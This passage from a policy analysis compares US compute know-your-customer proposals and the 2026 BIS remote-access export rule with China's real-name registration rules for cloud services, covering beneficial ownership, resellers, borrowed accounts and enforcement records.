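Reporting a customer would not by itself bar them from renting compute. Egan and Heim wanted a separate change to the export rules to stop companies on the Entity List from renting above the threshold without a licence. Providers would keep records of which customers they accepted and refused.

This list was offered for consultation, and Congress has not enacted it. The proposal would build on Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed in January 2021 and which told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers. It suggested light checks for all users and full due diligence for the largest.

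### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

President Biden added to those instructions in Executive Order 14110, his order on AI. Three months later, on 29 January 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued a proposed rule for IaaS, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Comments were due by 29 April.

The main concern behind the rule is foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them, and move to new ones before investigators can trace them. They may also rent through foreign resellers, which buy capacity from American providers and sell it on, and which might keep no record of their own customers. Like the lawmakers behind China's Anti-Fraud Law, the bureau therefore had no reason to exempt small accounts. Its definition of IaaS covers free trials, small virtual servers, whole machines and proxy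 services, but not domain name registration, which the Chinese law covers.

The duty would apply to American providers and resellers, but not to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. Providers would have to verify only their foreign customers, but to identify them they would first have to establish whether each applicant and all of its beneficial owners are "U.S. persons". The term covers citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under American law and anyone located in the United States. A Chinese student in Boston would therefore count as a U.S. person, but an American company with a 30% owner in Shanghai would have to be verified as a foreign customer.

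#### Identity and verification

Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have to collect:

- the customer's name, including all names under which a business has traded;
- the address, and the locations from which the customer will use the service;
- for an organisation, the country or state under whose laws it exists and the names of its beneficial owners;
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet;
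- an email address and a telephone number;
- the internet addresses from which the customer uses or manages the account, with the date and time of each access.

Providers could only collect the last item over time. The bureau's explanatory text describes collecting the basic data from all applicants, but the rule itself requires the full list only from foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners.

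The list does not include a national identity number. After reading comments on an earlier notice, the bureau concluded that checking these numbers would be too burdensome and was not necessary to verify identity. An ordinary customer also would not have to explain what the computing is for.

Each provider would write its own procedures, called a customer identification program, to suit its size, products and risks. It could rely on documents, other methods, or both. The procedures would have to let it form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who each foreign customer and beneficial owner is. This gives more guidance than the Chinese statutes do, though two providers could still reach a reasonable belief in very different ways.

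The proposal is less clear about customers who fail the check. One clause calls for verification before the account opens. Another lets customers use an account while the provider is still checking them, on terms the provider sets, such as restricted access or closer monitoring. The bureau asked for comments on whether to allow that.

Providers would have to recheck customers' information periodically, require customers to report new beneficial owners, and keep each customer's records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used.

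#### Owners and resellers

The definition of beneficial owner is the one Egan and Heim borrowed, which requires either 25% ownership or substantial control. If five people each own 20% of a company, none of them meets the ownership test, so the provider has to work out whether any of them has substantial control. The bureau invited comments on what "substantial control" should mean.

A foreign reseller would be responsible for checking the identities of its own customers. The American provider would have to make sure that the reseller had a written identification program that met the required standard, and give the department a copy within ten days if asked. If the provider knew that a reseller had not fixed a failing, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. The provider would not normally receive the names of the reseller's customers.

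#### What the government would receive

The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that cloud providers certify their customer identification programs to the Commerce Department every year. Providers would describe how they verify customers and detect attacks, state how many customers they have, list their foreign resellers, and report how many foreign accounts remain unverified. The department could then inspect a program, demand changes or ask for an audit. The proposal did not include a government database of cloud customers.

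The department could exempt a provider from the identity checks if the provider ran an approved anti-abuse program that looked for warning signs such as suspicious documents or unusual account activity. When deciding whether to do so, it would consider whether the provider cooperates voluntarily with investigators. The department could also restrict or ban accounts for particular foreigners or customers in a particular country if it found a pattern of malicious use.

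Providers would have a separate duty to report large AI training runs, with no exemption. A provider would have to file a report within 15 days of either a transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large model with abilities useful for cyberattacks, or learning of such a transaction. A provider with reason to know of a transaction would be treated as knowing of it, so it could not protect itself by avoiding the facts. Foreign resellers would report to the provider, which would pass the report on.

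Each of these reports to the government would identify the customer and its ultimate beneficial owner, and give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the type of chip. It would also describe how the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, are protected from theft, and list relevant security breaches in the past four years. The proposal does not specify the size of model that would trigger a report. The department was to set the technical conditions later and update them.

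The duty to report could arise after the contract was signed. In one of the bureau's examples, an American company agrees to train a model too small to require a report, but has to report if changes during training give it reason to believe that the model will meet the conditions. Another example covers an investor that pays a foreign AI company partly in cloud credits.

The penalties for a large sale would be heavier than China's. The maximum civil fine would be the greater of $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. On a $50 million computing contract, the fine could reach $100 million, compared with about $735,000 under the Anti-Fraud Law. Wilful violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

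### Why the proposed rule binds nobody yet

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which was part of the basis for the rule (Federal Register, 2025). The provisions on training-run reports and checks by foreign resellers were based on that order.

The 2021 order behind the basic identity checks appears to still be in effect. A March 2026 notice in the Federal Register lists it among the measures taken in the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. FR Tracker, an unofficial site that follows federal rulemaking, gives no effective date or matching final rule in its entry for the rule itself, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

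The identity checks are probably still a proposal, which the department could complete under the 2021 order, while the training reports would probably need a new legal basis. The tracker is weak evidence, though, and does not show whether the department has quietly dropped the plan.

### Binding export rules on remote access

Meanwhile, US export law now in effect requires providers to ask some questions about their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security had earlier advised, in 2009 and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export controls, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

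Export controls on the chips themselves already depended on more than the buyer's location. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, states that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to buyers based in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. They also need one if the buyer is elsewhere but its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in one of those places. The requirement dates from November 2023.

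The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a final rule published on 15 January, loosened one part of export licensing for China. Officials consider exports to China of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents case by case, subject to conditions, instead of presuming that they will refuse.

The larger change came on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's interim final rule on remote access took effect. An interim final rule is binding but open to revision, and the bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to prevent customers from getting round the chip controls through data centres in third countries.

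Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's alert, sets out the test. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. Computing is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the export rules' measure of chip capacity. TPP is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s.

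This test measures capacity, whereas Egan and Heim's threshold measures work done. A data centre would exceed the limit by giving Chinese companies 800 H200s for a single day, but not by giving them 700 for a year. The plural "companies" suggests that capacity serving all such customers counts together. Linked data centres that share their workloads count as one. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on how capacity is added up.

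The rule also applies to data centres that already have their chips. An operator that begins serving covered customers above the threshold may need a licence even if it was not a party to the original export. Operators that were already serving such customers before the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

In practice, a large operator now has to know where its corporate customers and their ultimate parents have their headquarters, and how much capacity each receives. Either proposal would require it to know more about owners. Checking for a parent company can give a different result from checking for beneficial owners. If a Chinese citizen personally owns a company headquartered in Singapore, the company has no Chinese parent, but a beneficial-ownership check would identify the citizen. If a Singapore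 company instead belongs to a Chinese corporation with thousands of small shareholders, a parent check would identify the corporation, but a beneficial-ownership check with a 25% threshold may identify nobody.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain and the EU were further from requiring customer checks when Egan and Heim surveyed them in 2023. In a policy paper that year, the British government warned against unnecessary burdens on companies using AI, although officials were considering whether to measure computing as part of overseeing large models. The EU's draft AI Act had no requirements based on the amount of computing.

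The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The model's developer must then notify the European Commission, but that provision doesn't require the company that rented out the chips to identify or report the developer.

### The elements of the comparison

The American texts use similar terms for different requirements. "Compute quantity" may mean the total computation done or the capacity available, and "intended use" may mean a customer's own account of its plans or only whether it is training a large model. The table lists what each text would require a provider to know or do, though only the requirements in the last column are law.

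| Element | Egan and Heim: proposal, 2023 | Commerce's IaaS rule: proposed, 2024 | Remote-access rule: binding since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Yes, for customers above the threshold | Yes, for foreign customers of any size | Where the corporate customer has its headquarters |
| Verification | Yes, including against official registers | Yes, to a "reasonable belief" | Liability depends on the company's "knowledge" |
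| Beneficial owner | Yes: 25% or substantial control | Yes: 25% or substantial control | Ultimate parent company instead |
| Reseller's customers | Yes, where relevant | Yes, but a foreign reseller does the checking | Counts computing provided "to or for" covered companies |
| Compute quantity | Yes, as total operations | Only for large training runs | Yes, as capacity above 12 million TPP |
| Intended use | Yes, in general terms | Only whether a foreign customer is training a large model | Not part of the threshold test |
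| Reporting | High-risk customers | Yearly certification; large training runs by foreign customers | Licence application |

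## The main views on whether China's rules already match those proposals

Hardly anyone seems to have compared China's cloud rules with the Western proposals in print. Writers on compute KYC mostly leave out real-name registration, while work on registration mostly focuses on speech rather than AI chips. Egan and Heim, for example, reviewed the positions of the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia to see who might join an American scheme, but did not discuss what China already required of its own providers.

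*Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, by the policy consultants Allison and Triolo (2024), comes closest to addressing the question. They want AI developers to report large training runs to their own governments, which would then share selected information with each other. They think any such framework must eventually accommodate China, and that Beijing would be more likely to join a multilateral scheme than one that came directly from Washington. They do not mention real-name registration, but it affects how much of the system they want already exists in China. Part of it does if Chinese cloud companies already know their customers in the sense the proposals intend, but much less does if the companies know only their customers' names.

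Three main views are possible. The first two have no declared supporters, so the case for each has to come from the legal texts and from commentary on the American proposals. The third has supporters, though they write about speech and policing.

### The case that China already meets or exceeds the proposals

Whether China's rules already match the proposals depends largely on what KYC means. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on the role of compute providers in AI regulation, treats it as another name for identity verification. The Chinese version of Interconnected's newsletter article *AI is turning clouds into banks* explains the term as 实名客户, "real-name customer", using the same word for "real name" as the Chinese term for real-name registration. By that definition, China has clearly had KYC for cloud services since December 2022, while the American identity checks are still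 a proposal.

China's rule asks every customer for identification, so it avoids a problem that critics found in the American one. A foreigner could escape a check meant only for foreign customers by claiming to be American, unless Americans had to prove their status too. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, raised this objection in *Comments to the U.S. Commerce Department on Deterring Malicious Cyber-Enabled Threats* (2021). The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group for hosting and cloud companies, made the same objection to the proposed rule in its 2024 comments to the department.

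China's rules also have no threshold to evade. Under a scheme that applies only above a set amount of computing, a customer may stay anonymous by splitting a project among several accounts, but in mainland China each account still needs a name. Interconnected goes further and argues that if the aim is to keep foreign adversaries away from AI chips, the customer's identity matters most and a threshold is the wrong trigger. Training costs keep falling, so the threshold would have to keep changing, and an American regulator would want to know about a terrorist group or SenseTime, a Chinese AI company on a US blacklist, even if it ran only a tiny job.

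Chinese identifiers could also make it easier for providers to coordinate their checks. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers KYC technically straightforward for a single provider but difficult to coordinate across several, because a customer refused by one provider can spread the work among others. In China, a person's ID number and a company's unified social credit code are the same at every provider. Article 21 of the Anti-Fraud Law does not require providers to compare their customer lists, but they would at least have a common identifier for matching customers. The Commerce Department left national identity numbers out of its list of identifying information.

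The companies apply the rule. Huawei Cloud does not let unverified customers buy its mainland services, and Tencent Cloud's *Identity Verification* extends the requirement to customers of its international site who want to use mainland servers. Amazon Web Services also requires verification before anyone can use its Chinese regions, and cites Chinese law as the reason. In its draft, by contrast, the Commerce Department considered letting customers start work while the provider was still checking them.

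The cost of checking identity also differs. ITIF observed in 2021 that where electronic identification is not widely available, someone has to check documents from many countries and in many languages by hand. The Commerce Department estimated that a review would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition countered with a 2022 survey in which banks reported that a KYC review took between 31 and 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500. One coalition member estimated that a smaller cloud company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up an identification programme. In China, the state has already built the registers and the apps, so an Alibaba customer whose legal representative is available can pass in a few minutes.

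But that last comparison makes China's system look better than it is. Bank reviews take so long partly because they cover ownership and risk, and a check that leaves those out will be quicker. The trade group also had a strong incentive to choose an alarming figure. The comparison does support the narrower point that China can confirm a name with very little effort.

One might also doubt that the rules are enforced. *Real-Name Registration Rules and the Fading Digital Anonymity in China* (Lee and Liu, 2016) found enforcement of the earlier rules "far from satisfactory". Most internet companies had hesitated to comply fully because verification cost so much. Sina, which ran a large microblogging service, had even warned its American investors that the authorities might shut it down for failing to register users properly. But that was before the Cybersecurity Law took effect, and the big cloud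 companies now build the check into the purchase. Enforcement was also slow to start in American banking. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston, less in nominal terms than the maximum fine under China's Anti-Fraud Law, brought a sharp rise in reports.

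China's rule is already in force and covers more customers than any of the American texts, but it may require less information from each customer. It "meets or exceeds" those texts only if it covers at least as many customers and requires at least as much information from each.

### The case that registration establishes a name and little else

Banking, where the Western proposals found their model, treats identification as the beginning of the job. Egan and Heim list six duties that American law places on financial institutions:

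- run a customer identification programme;
- assess risk;
- look more closely at customers who pose a higher risk;
- identify and verify beneficial owners;
- monitor customers over time;
- report suspicious activity.

Real-name registration plainly covers the first. Chinese legislators knew the difference, since the Anti-Fraud Law requires banks to conduct due diligence and identify beneficial owners, but requires cloud companies only to obtain the user's real identity. This is perhaps the best evidence for the second view, because it comes from the Chinese statute rather than a Western definition.

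Recent writing on compute KYC also uses the term in the wider sense. In Ansari's version, the provider verifies identity, "including beneficial ownership, key personnel, and stated purpose". *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which sets out how governments could pause frontier AI development, extends KYC to a customer's intent and patterns of use, and aims to restrict large-scale computing to "verified, approved users". Article 21 requires only that customers give their true identity. It doesn't require anyone to decide whether a customer should have access to a large amount of compute, such as ten thousand chips.

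On this view, the lack of a threshold looks like a defect, although the first view counts it in China's favour. In *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (2024), published by Nicholas Welch on the newsletter ChinaTalk, the policy researcher Tim Fist notes that a provider can learn a lot from ordinary billing data. Somebody with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips on a fast network, for example, is "probably not hosting a fashion blog". Real-name registration requires the same information from small and large customers, so a regulator with millions of verified names still has to work out which few dozen matter. Egan and Heim similarly rejected the idea of covering all AI models because it would collect too much information to be useful and burden the industry heavily.

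A name may also be least informative about the customers who matter most. Fist argues that anyone who can afford to train a frontier model can also afford false identification and shell companies. ITIF expected the worst offenders to use stolen payment details or buy verified accounts on the black market. In 2023 a committee advising the US president on telecommunications security concluded that identity checks on foreign cloud customers "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by malicious foreigners, a finding the Internet Infrastructure Coalition quotes. The finding concerns hackers, who need little computing power and can move quickly. It applies only in part to a company training a large model, which needs a lot of computing power for weeks.

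These writers were not discussing Chinese law, but their arguments show that checking only names would miss much of what the proposals would require providers to find out. The arguments do not show that Chinese companies check only names. Even going by the legal texts alone, "little else" is a slight exaggeration, because Article 22 of the Anti-Fraud Law makes providers recheck abnormal accounts that they suspect of involvement in fraud, and MIIT's data-centre guidance calls for compute providers to watch for abnormal use. Chinese law therefore does sort customers by risk, but mainly by the risk that they are involved in fraud.

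The apparent size of the gap also depends on which proposal is compared with China's rules. Egan and Heim's full questionnaire for frontier developers asks for far more than a name. The Commerce Department's proposed identity checks are much closer to the Chinese rule, because they too would apply to customers of any size and would not require ordinary customers to say what the computing was for. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition even accused the department of the same fault that the second view finds in China's rules. It complained that the draft called itself "risk-based" but gave providers no way to tell which customers needed less scrutiny. The coalition asked for criteria such as the level of computing power and the likelihood of misuse. The clearest difference between the department's proposal and the Chinese rule is in how they treat beneficial ownership. However, the coalition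 also reported that American providers "rarely, if ever" asked about beneficial owners at the time, so this is a difference between China's rules and American plans rather than American practice.

### The case that real-name registration is an instrument of policing

Supporters of the third view object to the comparison itself. Human Rights Watch (2026), in *China: Cybercrime Bill Entrenches Censorship, Surveillance*, describes real-name registration as a way for the authorities to identify online commentators and link phone use to individuals, "limiting anonymous expression, infringing on privacy rights, and chilling free speech". It expects the draft cybercrime law to make people easier to trace across platforms by combining the telecom, internet and banking rules in one framework. The draft would also require service providers to give the police technical assistance and decryption for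 purposes the organisation considers far too broad.

In *China's Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025), Chinese Human Rights Defenders and ARTICLE 19, an organisation that campaigns for free expression, criticised the national online identity service while its rules were still a draft. They traced real-name registration back to 2009, when municipal governments began to require real names on bulletin boards, messaging services and microblogs. A person banned from Weibo, the microblogging site, can still use other sites, but they warned that if the state's network number ever replaced other ways of logging in, the authorities could shut someone out of every participating platform by revoking a single credential. They also reported that a law professor at Tsinghua University lost the use of her Weibo account after suggesting that the plan's real purpose was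 tighter control over online speech, and that a philosophy professor who published a critical essay lost his permanently. The two groups want China to repeal all its real-name provisions and recognise a right to anonymity online.

*New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain* (Nie, 2026), published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, comes closest to addressing the cloud. Nie argues that the draft cybercrime law would extend real-name registration from apps to the network itself, partly by banning tools that switch network addresses to evade the registration rules. The result would be "a one-to-one mapping between a user's physical identity and their digital footprint". Servers matter because anyone who wants to run an independent website, or a relay around the state's internet filters, needs one. Nie also stresses that the police would decide most penalties,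 including detention, without a prosecutor or a trial.

Nie calls the draft's concern with telecom fraud and online gambling a "pretext". The Ministry of Public Security's own explanation, which Nie quotes, describes "massive and deeply entrenched black and grey industrial chains" behind online crime and says that pursuing individual cases cannot stop its growth. The Anti-Fraud Law, which does name cloud services, has the same declared aim. Human Rights Watch accepts that the draft addresses legitimate concerns, including fraud, child pornography and illicit finance, but objects that it goes well beyond them. This reading seems fairer than Nie's, because a government can want to use the same register both to catch fraudsters and to silence critics. The evidence offered for the second aim does not show that the first is insincere.

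A rule's motive does not determine what information it yields. A cloud company's match between a face and an ID number is equally reliable whether legislators had fraudsters, dissidents or AI developers in mind. The Commerce Department wrote its identity checks mainly with hackers in mind, and nobody thinks this makes them useless for finding out who rents chips. Anyone who argues that the similarity between China's rules and the Western proposals is misleading would have to show a difference in the records or in who can use them.

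People may answer identity checks differently when they fear whoever is asking. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition warned that invasive checks encourage customers to give false information or go elsewhere, and if that is true of an American rule, it could well be true of a Chinese one. The procedures for revealing a name may also differ. Lee and Liu point out that hardly anyone online is untraceable in any country, because some company usually holds enough information to identify them. They describe American "John Doe" lawsuits, brought against a defendant whose name is not yet known, as a compromise between anonymity and accountability. China, they argue, uses companies' resources for political surveillance, and the companies comply to keep their place in a very profitable market. A regulator in another country might reasonably hesitate to build on such a system, even if the names it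 collects are accurate.

The third view therefore contains two claims, and one could be true without the other. Real-name registration might be a bad model for a country that values anonymous speech even if Chinese records are quite informative about who rents computing power.

Critics say Western proposals also threaten free speech and privacy. The Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, warned the Commerce Department in *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) that the American rule would endanger free speech online. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition predicted that the rule would most harm people living under repressive governments, who depend on foreign privacy services that might have to turn them away if they could not prove their identity. Allison and Triolo report that French AI experts warned President Macron about the risk to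 privacy and trade secrets. Lee and Liu noted that policymakers in other countries had explored real-name rules, and that Google, Facebook and LinkedIn had shown a similar interest.

Egan and Heim's threshold would spare most people this intrusion, because a blogger or a small business would use far too little compute to reach it. China's rule covers every customer, which makes it look stronger on the first view but is also a large part of what makes it objectionable on the third.

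### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to four questions:

- **Who uses the account?** The first view needs a verified name to lead to the person actually using the machines. ITIF's warning about bought accounts gives a reason for doubt.
- **Who owns the customer?** A company's registered name may or may not be enough to find the people who control it.
- **What is the computing for?** The second view treats purpose as part of knowing a customer, while the first can do without it.
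- **Who can rely on the records?** A register that serves the Chinese police well might be of no use to a foreign government or a cloud company abroad.

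## Does a verified name identify the person using the account?

After an identity check, a cloud provider knows who registered the account but may not know who uses the machines. The difference is usually innocent. A company's legal representative scans their face once, and then its engineers use the account, often through sub-accounts that nobody checks separately. The registered name is still useful in these cases because the company answers for its staff and can find out which of them did what.

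The name is much less useful when the registered holder has nothing to do with the work. Someone may have registered with forged papers or another person's. A real person may have passed the check and then lent or sold the account. A customer may also have rented capacity in its own name and resold it to people the cloud company doesn't know. A stricter check at sign-up helps mainly against false papers. A live face scan makes it harder to pose as someone else, but it can't expose a willing holder, whose face and ID number are both genuine.

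Some people willingly register accounts in their own names for others to use. *China cracks down on personal data crimes, discloses typical cases* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, describes cases that the Ministry of Public Security released on 11 August. In one, a gang paid people to register online shop accounts and business licences in their own names, then sold the credentials for use in money laundering. In another, the suspects bought large numbers of verified accounts on the messaging app WeChat and the video app Douyin and resold them to fraud syndicates abroad.

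As Xinhua describes them, neither case involved a cloud account, but the business licences are relevant because a company set up this way has a genuine code on the official register and a real legal representative. A cloud company could run every check in its procedure, get correct answers, and still not learn who was behind the order.

### How the law treats a borrowed name

The National People's Congress tried to deal with this in Article 31 of the Anti-Fraud Law. It bans people from illegally trading, leasing or lending phone cards, bank accounts, payment accounts and internet accounts. It also bans them from helping somebody else pass real-name verification, and from applying for a card or account under another person's identity or by pretending to act for them. The list of accounts doesn't mention cloud accounts, but it ends with "etc.", and a cloud account is an internet account in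 the ordinary sense. The law doesn't explain when lending is legal, but the word "illegally" is presumably there so that employees can use their firm's account.

Article 44 sets penalties on the same scale as the draft cybercrime law, with fines of up to ten times the gains and, in serious cases, up to 15 days' detention. Even an offender who earned nothing can be fined up to RMB 200,000 (about $29,000), so lending an account to a friend for free is also risky. Article 31 adds sanctions that may hurt more than the fine. Once the police confirm the offence, it can go on the person's credit record, and companies may restrict their existing accounts, stop offering them new services or limit their internet access.

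These penalties discourage name-borrowing, but they don't help the cloud company detect it. The law relies mainly on the second check in Article 22 for that, which a company must carry out when it suspects an abnormal account of fraud or when the authorities require it. Article 25 adds a general duty of "reasonable care" to watch for customers who use server hosting, network storage and similar services to support fraud.

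All of these duties depend on signs of fraud. A swindler's account may well show some, such as a link to a phone card that the police already know about. But a customer that trains an AI model under a borrowed name may pay its bills and make steady use of its chips, as a good customer would, leaving the company no reason under Article 22 to check its identity again.

If the company checked again, it would learn only that the registered holder is still available and willing to cooperate, not who is using the account. Someone paid to lend a name could pass the second check as easily as the first. The repeated checks in the draft cybercrime law would have the same limit, although they would catch accounts whose holders had sold them and no longer cooperated. They would also make borrowed names harder to use, because the holder would have to remain available for each check.

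A borrowed name is still more useful to an investigator than no name, even though it doesn't identify the person using the account. The name usually belongs to a real person, whom the police can find and ask who took over the account.

### Capacity that the customer sells on

Reselling computing power is an ordinary business. A company might rent a thousand chips from a cloud company and sell hours on them to smaller developers. The cloud company has verified the reseller, but this doesn't settle whether anyone has to verify the developers.

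Article 9 of the Anti-Fraud Law makes phone companies responsible for ensuring that their agents register users' real names. The companies must write the agents' registration duty into their contracts, including what happens if the agents break it. The same rules apply to mobile resale companies, which sell phone service over another company's network.

Article 12 goes further for the SIM cards built into connected devices such as trackers and meters. The phone company must assess the risk posed by each buyer of these cards, refuse those who fail, and technically restrict what the cards can do and which equipment they work in. A business that buys the cards and sells devices containing them must verify and register its own customers, and report their identities, its sales and its stock to the phone company. If somebody uses a card abnormally, the phone company must act, for instance by suspending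 the service or rechecking the user's identity and what the card is for.

Article 21, which covers the cloud, has no equivalent. It tells companies that offer cloud services to identify "their users" and stops there.

| | Phone service (Article 9) | SIM cards in devices (Article 12) | Cloud services (Article 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who identifies the final user | The phone company or its agent | The business that sells the device | Whoever provides that user with the cloud service |
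| Must the supplier make sure this happens? | Yes, partly through the contract | Not expressly, but it receives the results | Not stated |
| Does the supplier receive the final user's name? | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |

A reseller that offers cloud services to the public is itself a provider under Article 21, so it has to identify its own customers. But Article 21 does not require the company that owns the chips to collect those customers' names, check whether the reseller collects them, or drop a reseller that doesn't. A regulator trying to trace one training run would have to go from company to company, and could not get past the first one that kept no records. A company that shares its rented chips with an affiliate or a client might also argue that it isn't offering a cloud service, and so is not a provider and has no "users" to identify.

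Rules below the level of the statute could fill the gap, but MIIT's data-centre guidance of January 2025 sets no identity check of its own. A notice on domain names, in force since 1 January 2018, comes closer. According to the English version published by UCloud (2017), a Chinese cloud company, internet access providers must verify who runs a website and, in some circumstances, cut off service. The check goes beyond the account holder, but it covers only websites, and somebody who trains a model on resold chips doesn't need to run one.

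Licence conditions or contracts could also make cloud resellers do what Article 9 requires of phone agents. A cautious provider would want such a term anyway, because a reseller's customers can get the provider into trouble. However, a contract only binds the companies that sign it, and a reseller may have resellers of its own. Some providers are also willing to rely on intermediaries. Huawei Cloud, for example, accepts identity checks done by certain partner sites without repeating them.

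### What regulators have punished

The best-documented case against a cloud company dates from September 2017, about three months after the Cybersecurity Law took effect. Guangdong's telecom regulator found that Alibaba Cloud had provided network access services without requiring users' true identity, and ordered the company to correct this. *China's New Cybersecurity Law Brings Enforcement Crackdown* (2017), a review of early cases by the law firm Jones Day, describes the finding and the order but mentions no fine. Xu (2017) reported the same order on 19 September in *Alibaba's cloud service receives correction order over failure to authenticate user identities*.

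The case is evidence that the Cybersecurity Law's identity provision, now Article 26, covers cloud companies. The Guangdong regulator evidently thought that "network access" included their services, five years before the Anti-Fraud Law named them.

The regulator treated Alibaba Cloud more leniently than Shenzhen Sanren, which offered phone calls over the internet to unidentified users. In the same round, it fined Sanren RMB 50,000 and made it stop operating and close its website until it had corrected the violations. *China's cyber security law enforcement actions are on the way* (2017), by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, describes the Guangdong action as the first in which a local telecom regulator used its powers under the new law. By 16 October, the authorities had publicised 15 cases of all kinds under that law. Two-thirds ended mainly in warnings or orders to correct, and the rest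 in fines of RMB 10,000 to 500,000.

Jones Day also records that in August 2017 internet regulators in Zhejiang accused Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, of selling network accounts, among other things, and ordered it to act against the shops responsible.

Zhejiang's telecom regulator later issued another order against Alibaba Cloud, but this one concerned a leak, not missing checks as in 2017. According to TechNode's *Regulator orders Alibaba Cloud to rectify after a 2019 data leak* (2021), the company leaked customers' registration details to outside partners in November 2019 without the customers' consent. Alibaba Cloud admitted the leak and said that an outsourced worker was responsible. The case is somewhat relevant to false papers because the details a company collects to identify its customers can also help someone impersonate them. TechNode doesn't report that anybody used these records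 that way.

For 2019 there is a fuller collection, Zhonglun's *Cyber Security Annual Report*, in which a Chinese law firm lists the main penalties under the Cybersecurity Law. Three cases appear under real-name registration:

- In Heze, in Shandong province, police found that many of a network company's registered users had never verified their identity. They fined the company RMB 60,000 and its legal representative RMB 5,000, and made it suspend business. The company had also neglected its security and its logs, so the fine was not for identity alone.
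- In Beijing, police found incomplete developer information for 130 apps on the distribution platform 7k7k, and ordered the owner to correct it.
- Also in Beijing, police had warned an internet access company in 2018 for failing to keep its users' true identities. It missed the deadline to fix this, and they fined it RMB 9,000 and its manager RMB 3,000 under an older regulation.

A fourth case in the collection led to a much larger fine than these. In Changzhou, Jiangsu, somebody rented servers from a data centre and used them to distribute pirated and pornographic videos. Police fined the data centre RMB 100,000 for failing to filter the content, more than ten times what the access company in Beijing paid for ignoring a warning. Zhonglun doesn't discuss whether the data centre knew the renter's name. The firm's three most common types of case concern users' content, network security and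 personal data, not real-name violations. This suggests that regulators treated a missing name as a fairly minor offence at the time, though a law firm's selection is not a full record.

Recent figures are much larger. MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026) reports that local internet regulators summoned 5,811 websites and platforms in 2025, issued 1,646 warnings and fined 521 operators. That campaign covered content, data security and personal information, so we can infer little about identity checks from the totals.

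According to China Daily's *Telecom, online fraud cases continue to fall, but vigilance urged* (2026), the authorities had identified and dealt with nearly 200 million high-risk phone cards and more than 400 million internet accounts linked to fraud by the end of 2025. Police solved 258,000 fraud cases that year. They and the telecom regulators also ran special operations against the illegal sale and rental of phone cards.

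An MIIT official added that since 2025 the sector had inspected how companies apply the Anti-Fraud Law, and had held those that fell short to account. The newspaper's report names no cloud or hosting company among them, so it is unclear from the report whether any company that rents out servers has received the heavier Article 41 fines introduced by the Anti-Fraud Law.

The trade in verified credentials has continued despite several attempts to stop it. The State Council began a "Card Breaking" campaign against the illegal sale of SIM and bank cards in 2020, according to Caixin's *China Proposes New Law to Dismantle Cybercrime Supply Chains* (2026). The Anti-Fraud Law followed in 2022. In 2026 the Ministry of Public Security still thought the market serious enough to need another law.

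### Why the case counts don't give a rate

The figure of four hundred million accounts linked to fraud could mean that real-name registration is failing or that the police are very good at enforcing it. Some of these accounts may not have been borrowed, since swindlers can use their own. The figure also covers internet accounts in general, most of which probably have nothing to do with the cloud. Without the total number of accounts, we can't calculate what share were linked to fraud.

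Case counts have a more basic problem, which a simple formula shows:

cases found = accounts in the wrong hands × share of them that the police find

A thousand cases could mean that the police found half of 2,000 accounts used by someone other than the registered person, or 1% of 100,000. If twice as many officers investigate, the count may rise even though evasion stays the same or falls.

The trend in fraud is no better a measure. Xinhua's *China's telecom fraud cases fall for 8 straight months* (2026) reports that cases had been lower than a year earlier in every month since October 2025. Names may have become harder to borrow, but crackdowns abroad might explain the fall by themselves. Chinese police had helped to break up large fraud compounds in Myanmar and Cambodia, and some 58,000 suspects had been handed over to China since the start of 2025.

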